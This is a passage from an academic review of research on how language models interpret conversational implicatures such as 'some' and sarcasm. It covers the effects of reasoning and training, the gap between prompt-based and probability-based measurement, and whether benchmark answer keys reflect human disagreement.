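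The early rise in pragmatic readings is less general across models than the later fall. Qwen3-32B became steadily more literal, with most of the change after the first 128 tokens. Skywork-OR1 became more literal about "or" within the first 32 tokens and then changed little. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, words such as "technically" did not reliably mark the change. They came before it in only about a fifth of the Qwen3-8B traces that changed, and were just as common in traces that did not.

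These answers come from interrupted reasoning, so they don't show what the model would have concluded privately at that point. An interrupted model might also repeat the last possibility it mentioned. Still, the early answers were slightly useful. When Kou and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B's final answer with its answer after 128 tokens, accuracy on a separate set of "some" and "or" items rose from 1.2% to 20.5%.

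Another experiment suggests that the subject of the reasoning matters as well as its length. The researchers began the reasoning trace with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, and compared this with equally long sentences about reasoning carefully or checking what the words entail. Qwen3.5-9B read "some" pragmatically in 1.3% of items after ordinary thinking and in 44.9% with the sentence about intention. The sentence about careful reasoning raised the figure only to 11.5%, and the one about entailment to 5.1%. In Qwen3-8B, the sentence about intention reached 12.8%, barely above the 9.0% for the one about entailment. At least in the newer model, long reasoning need not end in a literal reading. This fits the gains from Gricean prompts, which also direct a model's reasoning towards the speaker.

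### Training and the literal reading

Developers often train reasoning models on mathematics and code, where they can check the answers automatically, and this training might teach models to treat language as logic. Kou and colleagues predicted that the literal reading of "some" would appear during that stage. They compared versions of several models saved at different points in training, and measured how often each read "some" pragmatically when it answered without thinking.

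| Model family | Stage of training | Pragmatic readings of "some" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | Base model | 75.6% |
| OLMo-3 | After training on written-out reasoning | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3 | After preference tuning | 53.8% |
| OLMo-3 | After final reinforcement learning | 32.1% |
| OLMo-3 | Base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics only | 78.2% |
| Tülu-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | 46.2% |
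| Tülu-3 | After preference tuning | 14.1% |
| Tülu-3 | After reinforcement learning | 14.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, preference tuning trains it towards the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass a check. In OLMo-3, the largest drop came when the model learned to imitate written-out reasoning, while in Tülu-3 it came with preference tuning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made no real difference when applied directly to the OLMo-3 base model.

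Imitating reasoning does not always have this effect either. A Qwen2.5 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces read "some" pragmatically 85.9% of the time, compared with 41.0% for its base model. The evidence therefore points to particular training recipes rather than reasoning training in general. Kou and colleagues note that this evidence is only correlational, because each training stage changes many things about a model at once.

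In OLMo-3, thinking lowered pragmatic readings by 32.1 points after preference tuning but by only 2.6 points after the final stage. The effect shrank as the model's answers without thinking became more literal, so a small effect can mean that a model already reads "some" literally.

### Step-by-step reasoning in Korean

Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step is a different test, because the model has not had the training that makes a reasoning model. *Pragmatic Competence Evaluation of Large Language Models for the Korean Language* compared chain-of-thought prompts with plain ones on 120 questions, 30 for each of Grice's four maxims. In one, Cheol-su is practising the violin and Yeong-hee remarks, "My dog plays it better." The right answer is that he plays terribly, and the literal option is that her dog is the better violinist. These are the scores of four of the five models:

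| Model | No examples, plain / step by step | Four examples, plain / step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40.0% / 35.6% | 56.9% / 47.5% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% / 77.2% | 89.2% / 84.4% |
| Gemini-Pro | 59.7% / 59.2% | 66.4% / 62.8% |
| HyperCLOVA X | 67.5% / 66.7% | 84.1% / 71.9% |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered every score in the table. The fifth model, LDCC-Solar, which is not in the table, gained three points without examples but failed to give usable answers in most of the other conditions. The researchers suggest that reasoning through the text kept the models close to its literal content, because the scenes were only a sentence or two long and left the important clues unstated. But with four examples, the models often chose several options at once, frequently including the literal one, so some of the lost points may come from failing to choose a single answer.

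The Korean questions require inference from context, which usually improved with thinking in the experiments of Kou and colleagues. The results may differ because of how the models were made to reason. When Kou and colleagues turned off Qwen3-8B's own thinking and asked for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, its accuracy on indirect answers was 75.4%, about the same as without any reasoning. With its own thinking, accuracy rose to 83.5%. Prompted reasoning did make the model interpret "some" more literally, though less so than its own thinking did. But neither kind of reasoning improved Qwen3-32B's accuracy on indirect answers, so this explanation is tentative.

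### Reasoning about other people's beliefs

In Grice's account, listeners must consider what a speaker knows and intends. This is part of what psychologists call theory of mind, the general ability to infer other people's beliefs, wishes and feelings. Tests of theory of mind are therefore another way to gauge whether longer reasoning helps with social understanding.

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three such tests. Reasoning models did better on one, but non-reasoning models did as well or better in most comparisons on the other two. In the hardest test, HiToM, models read stories in which people move objects while others are out of the room. They then answer questions such as where one person thinks another person thinks an object is, with up to four layers of belief. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3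 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. On the easier tests, the effort setting made little difference.

Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged thinking damages this kind of reasoning, but many of DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM may have occurred because the model reached the output limit before it could answer. They limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is about 8,000 characters at roughly four characters per token, and the errors clustered among answers of 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

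Another of their results fits this explanation. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. It scored 55.8% without thinking, so a moderate amount of reasoning helped this model. Removing the answer options raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1%. The researchers found that with options present, reasoning models searched for reasons to pick one instead of following the story.

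De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that reasoning helped when they altered familiar stories to mislead the models. Claude earned 10 of 14 points with thinking on and 7 with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys into a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues infer that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers already within its reach, rather than giving it a new ability, but the test had too few questions to do more than suggest this. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) also reports an advantage for models trained to think before answering, if their training data do not allow easy shortcuts.

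One of de Haan and colleagues' stories tests pragmatics directly. A boy has spilled flour all over the kitchen, and his father comes in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" With thinking on, Claude considered sarcasm but decided that the father had not yet seen the mess. With thinking off, it recognised the sarcasm. This is only one story, but the error resembles the handling of "some" in the traces, where a model considered the natural reading and then rejected it.

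### A different reading or a mistake

The literal reading of "some" is sometimes the right one. A model should answer "yes" when asked whether "Some elephants are mammals" is *true*, but "no" when asked whether it is a good way to describe the facts, since all elephants are mammals. A model that becomes more literal with thinking may still be able to derive the implicature but treat the question as one of strict logic. Counting only pragmatic answers as correct would mistake this for a loss of ability, so Kou and colleagues report which reading a model chose instead of marking it right or wrong.

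The choice still matters to users, because an assistant with thinking on is more likely to take "some of the tests failed" to allow that all of them did. This caution is justified if the speaker has seen only half of the results, but if she has read the full report, the assistant misses that she meant some tests passed. A good listener would therefore consider what the speaker knows.

Kou and colleagues tested this with short scenarios in which the speaker had checked either all of the objects or only some of them. A panel that checked 24 of these scenarios agreed that "some" was misleading when the description fit every object and the speaker had checked them all, but acceptable when she had checked only some. Most models' answers changed little between the two situations. In Qwen3-32B with thinking on, the gap in pragmatic readings was only 4.2 points, so its literal answers probably didn't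 come from careful reasoning about what the speaker knew. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, with a gap of 84.0 points at low effort. At high effort the gap narrowed to 62.5 points, so the extra thinking made this model less sensitive to the speaker's knowledge.

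## Do a model's answers agree with its probabilities?

Kou and colleagues asked a model questions to find out how it interpreted "some". Researchers who can see a model's probabilities can measure those directly instead. The two methods often disagree, and they go wrong in different ways when used to test implicatures.

Cho used both on sentences such as "The movie is good". A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and multiplying these word by word gives the probability of a whole sentence. For the direct measurement, Cho placed two rival sentences after the original and counted the model's reading as pragmatic if

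*P*("The movie is not excellent" | "The movie is good") > *P*("The movie is excellent" | "The movie is good").

In the metalinguistic measurement, the model was asked which sentence it could conclude from the original, with the denial as option 1 and the stronger claim as option 2. The reading counted as pragmatic if the model gave "1" a higher probability than "2". Both measurements compare probabilities, but the model continues a text about a movie in the first and a question about two sentences in the second.

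### Grammar and task demands

The comparison between a model's answers and its probabilities comes from research on grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English subject-verb agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If a prompt quotes the same words and asks what comes next, a model that answered perfectly would give each verb the same probability as before. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether models do this.

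Hu and Levy used three Flan-T5 models and three OpenAI models, the newest of which was text-davinci-003. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), judge the grammar of single sentences, and pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. Measuring the models' probabilities directly scored as well as prompting or better in nearly every case. The two methods agreed less the further the task and the question were from plain word prediction. They concluded that a failure on a metalinguistic prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

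The distinction between a model's competence and its performance conflicts with an argument by the linguist Roni Katzir. He argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence because a model, unlike a person, cannot use more time to recover from a slip. Reasoning models have weakened that argument, since many of them do better on hard problems when given more time.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) borrows an explanation from child psychology. A young child may have an ability but fail a test of it because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. Reducing them makes the test a purer measure of the ability, but not necessarily an easier one. For example, removing the story from a word problem leaves only the arithmetic, but doesn't make the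 arithmetic easier as using smaller numbers would.

Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on more and less demanding versions of four tasks. For grammar and word prediction, the more demanding version used metalinguistic prompts and the less demanding one used direct measurement. In the two reasoning tasks, models wrote an answer in the more demanding version and chose between given answers in the other. The more demanding versions generally produced lower scores. The gap was larger in smaller models, although this effect was not statistically clear in one of the reasoning tasks. In the two tasks where Hu and Frank followed a single model through its training, the less demanding version revealed the ability earlier.

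In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when their probabilities were measured directly, but larger ones did better with prompts. Agreement between the two methods was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

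Song and colleagues also found that a model's answers about grammar predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. The answers do contain information about grammar, but they aren't reports of the probabilities the model uses when it writes.

### A fixed preference that looked like guessing

"The intruders caused the victims to die" suggests a less direct killing than "The intruders killed the victims". Cong (2024), in *Manner implicatures in large language models*, tested this contrast by measuring models' probabilities directly. For each sentence, Cong compared the surprisal of two readings, that the intruders killed the victims "directly" or "indirectly". Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, and Cong averaged it over the tokens so that longer texts did not automatically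 score worse.

Seven open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, preferred the intended reading 45% to 52% of the time, which looks like guessing. Cong then applied a stricter test, in which a model had to prefer both "indirectly" after the long form and "directly" after the short one. Guessing would pass this test on 25% of the 96 pairs, but no model passed on more than about 6%.

GPT-Neo preferred "indirectly" after both sentences in 99% of the pairs, and Llama 2 preferred "directly" after both in 96%, so the models were not guessing. A model that always prefers the same word gets exactly one sentence of each pair right and therefore scores 50% on the first test and 0% on the second.

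Cong concluded that these models' training does not seem to give them significant competence in manner implicature. The scores support a narrower conclusion, that the models' general preference for one reading outweighed any effect of the speaker's wording. Llama 2 might have assigned "indirectly" a somewhat higher probability after "caused the victims to die" than after "killed the victims", and still have given "directly" the higher probability both times. Detecting such a shift would require measuring how much the probability of each reading changes between the two sentences.

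Cong also prompted two newer models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the prompts were about a different implicature, the one in "I'm not unaware of it". The experiment therefore can't show whether the two methods agree when applied to the same models and sentences. Cho designed the 2026 experiment to make that comparison.

### Why one average is not enough

People readily infer "not all" from "some", but they seldom infer "not hot" from "warm". Linguists call this variation between word pairs scalar diversity. Cho (2026) notes in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* that the variation remains even when experimenters carefully control the context.

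An average score doesn't show whether a model's inferences vary from word to word as people's do. Suppose people draw the inference 90% of the time for "some" and 10% of the time for "warm". A model that matched them on both words would average 50%, but so would a model that drew each inference half the time. A model that always drew both would score 100%, even though people rarely draw the inference for "warm". A better test is whether the inferences that are strong for people are also strong for the model.

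Testing a single word pair also limits what a study can show. Cho and Kim (2024), in *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, studied only "some" and "all". For 170 of 198 sentences with "some", BERT's internal representation was closer to that of the "not all" version than to that of the "possibly all" version. This result cannot show whether BERT would treat "warm" differently. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (2024) tested many adjectives and found that models had detailed information about their meanings but captured scalar diversity poorly. Larger models did not reliably do better.

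Pushing a model towards pragmatic readings can also remove the variation between word pairs. In the steering experiment, Cho shifted four open models' internal representations of sentences towards the pragmatic reading. Applying an equal shift to every word pair made pragmatic readings much more common, but the order of the pairs afterwards was almost unrelated to their order before, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.05. The correlations rose to between 0.27 and 0.39 when Cho used larger shifts for some grades of word pair than for others, but Cho had chosen those amounts in advance, so some of the variation came from the experimenter.

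Prompting a model to look beyond the literal meaning might have the same effect as the equal shift. It could raise the average score by making the model treat "warm" like "some", and this would look like an improvement in an experiment that reports only the average.

### Cho's comparison of the two measurements

Cho took 60 word pairs from a study by Ronai and Xiang and had GPT-4o write 100 sentences for each, which gave 6,000 items. Cho tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three of Qwen2, all with at most seven billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

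Cho questioned the models in two formats. In the yes-or-no format, Cho asked in one prompt whether the model could conclude "The movie is not excellent" from "The movie is good", and in another whether it could conclude "The movie is excellent" from the same sentence. The model's reading counted as pragmatic if "Yes" was more probable in response to the first prompt than to the second. The other format was the choice between options 1 and 2. Each format had three wordings: a simple question, the same question preceded by "You are a helpful writing assistant", and a longer version that presented the candidate sentences before the question.

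The prompts produced higher scores than direct measurement in every condition except some of the yes-or-no prompts with the smaller Flan-T5 models. Qwen2 had the largest gap, between its direct scores and its near-perfect scores in the choice format. None of the three wordings was consistently best.

The two measurements were also almost unrelated across items. Their correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, and even at 0.27 one measurement accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other.

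Cho concludes that neither method consistently outperforms the other, but the models generally scored higher when they answered questions. A higher score does not make a method more valid. Task demands can't explain the pattern, because the demands of answering questions should lower small models' scores the most, and these models are small. Two features of the design may explain it better.

### A model that always answers "1"

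In all of Cho's example prompts for the choice format, the pragmatic sentence is option 1, and the scoring formula always counts "1" as the pragmatic answer. Cho does not report reversing the order. A model that answered "1" to every prompt would therefore score 100% for every word pair.

Cho's results for Qwen2 look much like this. To measure scalar diversity, Cho arranged the 60 word pairs in order, plotted a model's accuracy on each, and calculated the slope of the line. A slope of zero means that accuracy did not fall along the order at all:

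| Model | Direct | Yes-or-no question: simple / assistant / longer | Choice of two: simple / assistant / longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | −1.52 | −0.28 / −0.25 / −0.39 | −1.15 / −1.34 / −2.05 |
| Flan-T5 Base | −1.90 | −2.21 / −2.15 / −1.40 | −2.00 / −1.49 / −2.01 |
| Flan-T5 Large | −1.17 | −2.37 / −2.37 / −1.40 | −2.24 / −2.16 / −2.28 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | −0.28 | −2.06 / −1.52 / −0.54 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
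| Qwen2 1.5B | −0.31 | −1.58 / −1.46 / −1.49 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Qwen2 7B | −0.29 | −2.25 / −2.23 / −1.21 | −0.003 / −1.91 / 0 |

In the choice format, seven of the nine Qwen2 slopes are exactly zero and another is almost zero. Cho interprets the flat lines to mean that the models assign the pragmatic reading uniformly, but a fixed preference for "1" would produce the same lines.

A preference for "1" is the more likely explanation for the Qwen2 models' answers, because the same models distinguished sharply between word pairs in the yes-or-no format, which compares the same two sentences without numbering them. But "The movie is excellent" clearly doesn't follow from "The movie is good", so a sensible reader who has to pick one sentence might also choose the denial every time, and seeing both sentences together could have made that choice easier.

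Such preferences are common. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a study in which 43 models tended to choose "A" even when the options were in random order. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias is weaker in larger models and that asking for step-by-step reasoning reduces it in almost all models. Cho's models were small and answered without reasoning, so they were especially prone to this bias.

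Researchers usually correct for this by asking each question twice, with the options reversed the second time, and averaging the results, as Hu and Levy, Hu and Frank, and Song and colleagues did. A model that always answered "1" would then score 50%. Until someone repeats Cho's choice test this way, the near-perfect Qwen2 scores are not good evidence that these models draw scalar implicatures.

### What direct measurement rewards

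The low direct scores are no more reliable as evidence that the models fail to draw the inference. The two rival sentences differ only by the word "not". For a model that reads from left to right, such as Qwen2, the words they share at the beginning cancel out, and the model passes only if

*P*("not") × *P*("excellent" after "not") > *P*("excellent" without "not"),

where all three probabilities depend on the preceding text, "The movie is good. The movie is". Suppose that the model gives "not" a probability of 5% at this point. "Excellent" would then have to be more than twenty times as probable after "not" as without it. Cho reports no correction for the extra word or for how rare negation is, so a model could fail most items for reasons that have little to do with implicature. When Ruis and colleagues compared probabilities, their two texts differed only in having "yes" or "no" in the same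 place, which avoids the problem of the extra word.

The grammar experiments avoid a further problem because their rival sentences express nearly the same message. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why this matters. They write the probability of a text *s* as

*P*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *m*, *g*) *P*(*g* | *m*) *P*(*m*),

where *m* is the message, *g* records whether the writer expresses it grammatically, and the sum covers all combinations of the two. A text can be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because people seldom have reason to express its message. GPT-2, for example, gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon. Comparing probabilities reveals grammatical knowledge only if the messages match closely.

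To test how a model interprets the speaker, Cho's two sentences must have opposite messages. The direct measurement therefore also depends on which message people are more likely to express next. If "The movie is good" already conveys that the movie is not excellent, a writer has little reason to add that in a separate sentence, and Grice's maxim of quantity would discourage it. A model that had learned this pattern might give a low probability to the denial that the movie is excellent *because* listeners draw the implicature.

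Some of these problems have partial remedies. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of scoring the PragMega questions, including one that averages to correct for length and one that corrects for how probable an answer is without the story and question. In Cho's test, the second correction would compare how much "The movie is good" raises or lowers the probability of each sentence. That would remove the general penalty for "not", but a writer would still have little reason to state what the first sentence implied.

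Tsvilodub and colleagues found that scoring the labels of the options worked best for three of their four models, while GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did slightly better when it wrote its own answers. The best method for a model also varied with the kind of question, so a researcher who tried several methods and reported only one could make a model look better or worse.

Some interpretations can't be measured directly from a model's probabilities. In "John infuriated Bill. He …", the probability of "He" is the same whether it refers to John or Bill. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) therefore had to use prompts to study such pronouns in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*. In three of four models, answers to a plain yes-or-no question matched human preferences best. Using the probability of "Yes" instead of the model's answer was never the best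 method.

### Slopes without human ratings

The slopes in Cho's table were meant to show whether the implicatures that are strong for people are also strong for models. That requires ordering the word pairs by how people interpret them. Cho says only that the pairs are ordered by "their tendency to trigger pragmatic interpretations", which could mean the tendency in people or in the model itself.

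The numbers suggest that Cho sorted the pairs by each model's own accuracy. None of the slopes is positive, which is what sorting from highest to lowest would guarantee. Some are also remarkably steep, assuming that they are in percentage points per word pair. If a model scored 100% on a share *q* of the 60 pairs and 0% on the rest, in perfect order, the slope would be about

−10*q*(1 − *q*).

No pattern with the same average can have a slope steeper than −2.5, so that is the limit for any model. Flan-T5 Large reached −2.37 with two of the yes-or-no prompts. If people's responses determined the ranking, this model would have drawn nearly all the implicatures in one half of it and hardly any in the other. That would be surprising in a small model whose prompted and direct scores were slightly negatively correlated. If the model's own scores determined the ranking, a steep slope would not be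 surprising.

The formula also shows that a slope depends heavily on the average score. A model that scores 3% overall cannot have a slope steeper than about −0.29, so Qwen2's shallow direct slopes may mostly reflect its very low scores. An even decline from 100% to 0% has a slope of about −1.7. A much steeper slope means that the model treats many word pairs as all or nothing, whereas Cho assumes that a steep slope means gradual variation.

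Cho doesn't report how each model's accuracy on the 60 word pairs correlates with the rate at which people draw the same inferences. That correlation would answer the original question. The word pairs come from a study of how this rate varies, so the comparison could start from existing human data.

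## Do the answer keys and answer formats measure the right thing?

Most tests of pragmatics score models against an answer key with one correct answer per item, rather than against how often people draw each inference. In *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, Lombardi and Lenci (2026) object to this because people's interpretations vary a lot.

Lombardi and Lenci wrote 708 items covering eight types of implicature and collected people's judgements to compare with the models' answers. They give examples of each type in a talk, *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models. Pragmatics or Theory of Mind?* (2026). In one, somebody asks what happened to the roast beef and is told, "The dog is looking very happy." Presumably almost everyone will infer that the dog ate it. Another item, "John and Jerry bought a piano", suggests that they bought one together,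 but a listener could reasonably think that each bought his own. An answer key does not show that the second item leaves more room for disagreement than the first.

### How often people disagree with the key

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, had 117 people answer 30 items from each of nine existing tests of social and common-sense reasoning. Their answers matched the keys 69.7% of the time on average, and 73% on a test of irony. On a test that asks whether remarks are supportive, they matched 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The key's answer for one item, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," is "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means definitely supportive.

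Some of this disagreement comes from remarks that are open to interpretation, and some from unclear questions. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) found unclear questions in an earlier study that had reported poor comprehension in models. In one item, Mary kissed Cleo and Alice, and the question is, "In this context, was Mary kissed?" The correct answer according to the key is "no", but people often return a kiss, and the question seems to invite that inference. Questions about kissing, hugging or greeting made up 40% of the items. People made more mistakes on these items too, so the models' errors there are poor evidence that they failed to understand the sentences.

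Goldberg and colleagues also showed how much a human baseline can depend on page layout. People scored 85% when they could reread the statements while answering and 73% when they could not. GPT-4 scored 81%, so whether it did better than people depended on the layout.

Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, gave people and models the same 36 items. Each had a short context, a remark and two interpretations to choose from. The right answer was an implied meaning for 21 items and the literal meaning for 15. Kang recruited 32 people and analysed the answers of the 20 who finished and passed all the attention checks.

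| Respondent | Literal items | Implied items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.7% | 89.8% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.3% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 66.7% | 80.6% |

The overall human figure seems to include the three attention checks, and would be 91.4% without them. Kang found no statistically clear difference between people and these two models, but a test with 36 items could easily miss a real difference. The models' prompt also indicated what to look for, because it explained the difference between implied and literal meaning.

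Both models did worst on remarks such as "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board." According to the answer key, this implies that she could have painted it but didn't. The only other option was that she could and did. Neither option suits a respondent who thinks the remark leaves open whether she painted it, a reading Kang acknowledges is plausible. There were only three implied items of this type, so one answer changes a model's score on them by 33 percentage points.

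Kang also measured probabilities directly and got scores of 44.4% and 55.6%, but used two older models, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa. We therefore can't tell which method is better by comparing these scores with those of the prompted models.

### Comparing a model with the spread of human answers

Suppose that 60% of people draw a certain inference and 40% do not. The majority answer becomes the key. These are the results for three imaginary models that each answer the item many times:

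| How often the model draws the inference | Score against the key | Distance from the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 40 points |
| 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 20% | 20% | 40 points |

The first model gets full marks but is 40 points above the human rate of 60%. The second matches the human rate exactly and scores 60%, as an average person would. The third is 40 points below the human rate, so it is as far from people as the first.

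For items with more than two answers, let *p*ₖ be the share of people who give answer *k* and *q*ₖ the share of the model's responses that do. One simple measure of distance is

*D* = ½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|,

which is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they have no answers in common. Ying and colleagues suggest two other measures, Kullback–Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance. The first can become infinite if a model never gives an answer that some people give, so it would penalise the model that always draws the inference very heavily. The second takes into account how far apart the answers are, which makes it suitable for rating scales.

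Scoring models by their distance from the human rate changes how the earlier result on Morosi and colleagues' biscuit conditionals looks. People gave the expected answer 57% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B gave it 17% of the time, so Llama was 40 points from the human rate. A model that always gave the expected answer would have been slightly farther away, at 43 points.

Ratings can also reveal differences that are lost with an answer key. "Even Tom solved it" suggests that Tom is not very able, while "Only Tom solved it" suggests that he is. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people's average ratings of ability were 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only", while the model's were 1.41 and 5.00. Both sets of averages would pass a key that just required a low rating for "even" and a high one for "only", but the model gave every "only" sentence the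 highest possible rating and people did not.

Averages over many items can also hide differences between models and people. Franke (2024), in *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*, compared models with people's choices in an experiment on pragmatic language use. The models did not capture how people's answers varied from item to item. Their predictions for whole groups of items fit the human averages, but only when Franke derived the predictions with certain methods.

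The idea that disagreement is information predates most of these tests. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argued that developers of language technology wrongly treat disagreement as noise to remove. But it needs interpretation, because a 60–40 split could mean that everyone is unsure or that people are sure and disagree. Ying and colleagues saw the second pattern in some irony items, where confident ratings clustered at both ends of the scale. A model that answers "ironic" in six out of ten runs matches the overall split, but it contradicts itself between runs, which none of those confident people would do.

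### When a single key is fair

A single answer key works well when nearly everyone agrees. In Kang's experiment, people chose the expected interpretation of the sarcasm items 99.2% of the time, so a model that misses them clearly differs from people. A single key is also fair when the question has a right answer regardless of what most people think, as in logic. A test about "some" meets that condition only if it specifies which reading to use, because both "some but not all" and "at least some" can be legitimate.

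A key may also be appropriate for an assistant that has to act on one interpretation. Suppose that speakers intend the inference as often as listeners draw it, which is 60% of the time in the example. An assistant that always draws it will be right 60% of the time. One that imitates the human split at random will be right only

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time. The first is the better guesser, although its answers resemble people's less. Ying and colleagues accordingly distinguish *human-level* performance, which means being right as often as people, from *human-like* performance, which means having similar patterns of answers, doubts and mistakes. A key can support a claim about the first but says little about the second.

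Test designers can try to keep only items on which people agree. Arai and Ren, for example, required the same answer from at least four of five people. With so few people, however, this filter lets through many disputed items. If 60% of the population favours one of two readings, at least four of five people will choose it 34% of the time. At least four will choose the less popular reading 9% of the time, and the answer key will then contain the minority's answer.

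### The human rate depends on the options

Scoring a model against people assumes a stable human rate to compare with. *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate* (Jasbi, Waldon and Degen, 2019) tested this assumption with 200 people. They saw a card showing a cat and a dog while a blindfolded character guessed, "There is a cat or a dog on the card." The guess is true but misleading, since "or" suggests just one animal.

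When participants could answer only "right" or "wrong", 38% of answers were "wrong", which researchers normally count as drawing the implicature. When other participants could also choose "kinda right" or "kinda wrong", only 6% of answers were "wrong", but 61% were something other than "right". The implicature rate for this second group is therefore 6% or 61%, depending on whether researchers count the middle answers as drawing the implicature.

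People apparently see a true but misleading sentence as having only a minor fault, but a yes-or-no question gives them no way to say so. A model's answers to such a question can therefore be compared only with people's answers to the same question. Even if the answers match, the model and people may still interpret the sentence differently.

### Choosing an interpretation and explaining it

All of these formats supply the possible answers. Yue, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature*, also asked models to explain remarks in their own words. Their test, SwordsmanImp, uses 200 dialogues from a Chinese sitcom. In one, Shitou has just been sick from drinking and demands more, and his sister Xiangyu mocks him by asking, "Aren't you capable of drinking a thousand ounces in one gulp?"

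In the first experiment, eight models chose among the implied meaning, the literal meaning and two wrong interpretations. In the second, five of the models explained 32 of the remarks, and 15 linguistics students rated how well each explanation matched the intended interpretation, a quality the researchers call reasonability:

| Model | Correct choices | Mean reasonability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.0% | 4.24 |
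| CausalLM 14B | 78.5% | 2.33 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55.0% | 3.17 |
| OpenBuddy-Llama2 13B | 42.5% | 2.11 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2 13B | 41.5% | 2.34 |

GPT-4 did about as well on the multiple-choice questions as ten native speakers, who averaged 93.1% on a sample of them. CausalLM beat GPT-3.5-Turbo by more than 23 points on the multiple-choice questions but was clearly worse at explaining. Yue and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice questions are not enough to evaluate a model.

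That conclusion is reasonable, but the scoring of the choices may account for some of the reversal. The study compared the probabilities of the letters A to D for CausalLM, while GPT-3.5-Turbo had to write out an answer. CausalLM also tended to slip into English or meaningless characters, which may have lowered its ratings even when its interpretation was right. For example, its explanation of Xiangyu's remark was mostly correct but included the English words "forgot his place". All of these models are now old, so the study is better evidence about the two formats than about what current models can do.

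### Judging a remark and producing one

A person can often tell that a remark is odd without being able to find a better one. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested whether 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, show a similar gap. Using the same items, the models judged a finished text as listeners and produced one as speakers.

One task was about choosing words such as "a" and "the". "A sun is shining" sounds odd because there is only one sun, and a speaker who can take that for granted should use "the". In the speaking role, models filled a gap in a German story with one of two words provided. In the listening role, they judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate. These are some of the scores:

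| Model | Judging | Producing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |

Many of the weaker models were much better at judging than at producing, even though producing meant only choosing between two words. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. A test made up only of judgements would therefore rank Qwen3-8B above both, although they always chose the right word and Qwen3-8B often didn't.

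Sieker and Zarrieß also asked whether judging an item correctly made a model more likely to produce the right word for that item. They calculated

Δ = *P*(produces correctly | judges correctly) − *P*(produces correctly | judges incorrectly).

GPT-4o produced the right word for 64% of the items it had judged correctly and for all of those it had judged incorrectly, a difference (Δ) of −36 points. If judging an item correctly went together with producing the right word, Δ would be clearly positive. Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that recognising a violation may even interfere with producing the right word.

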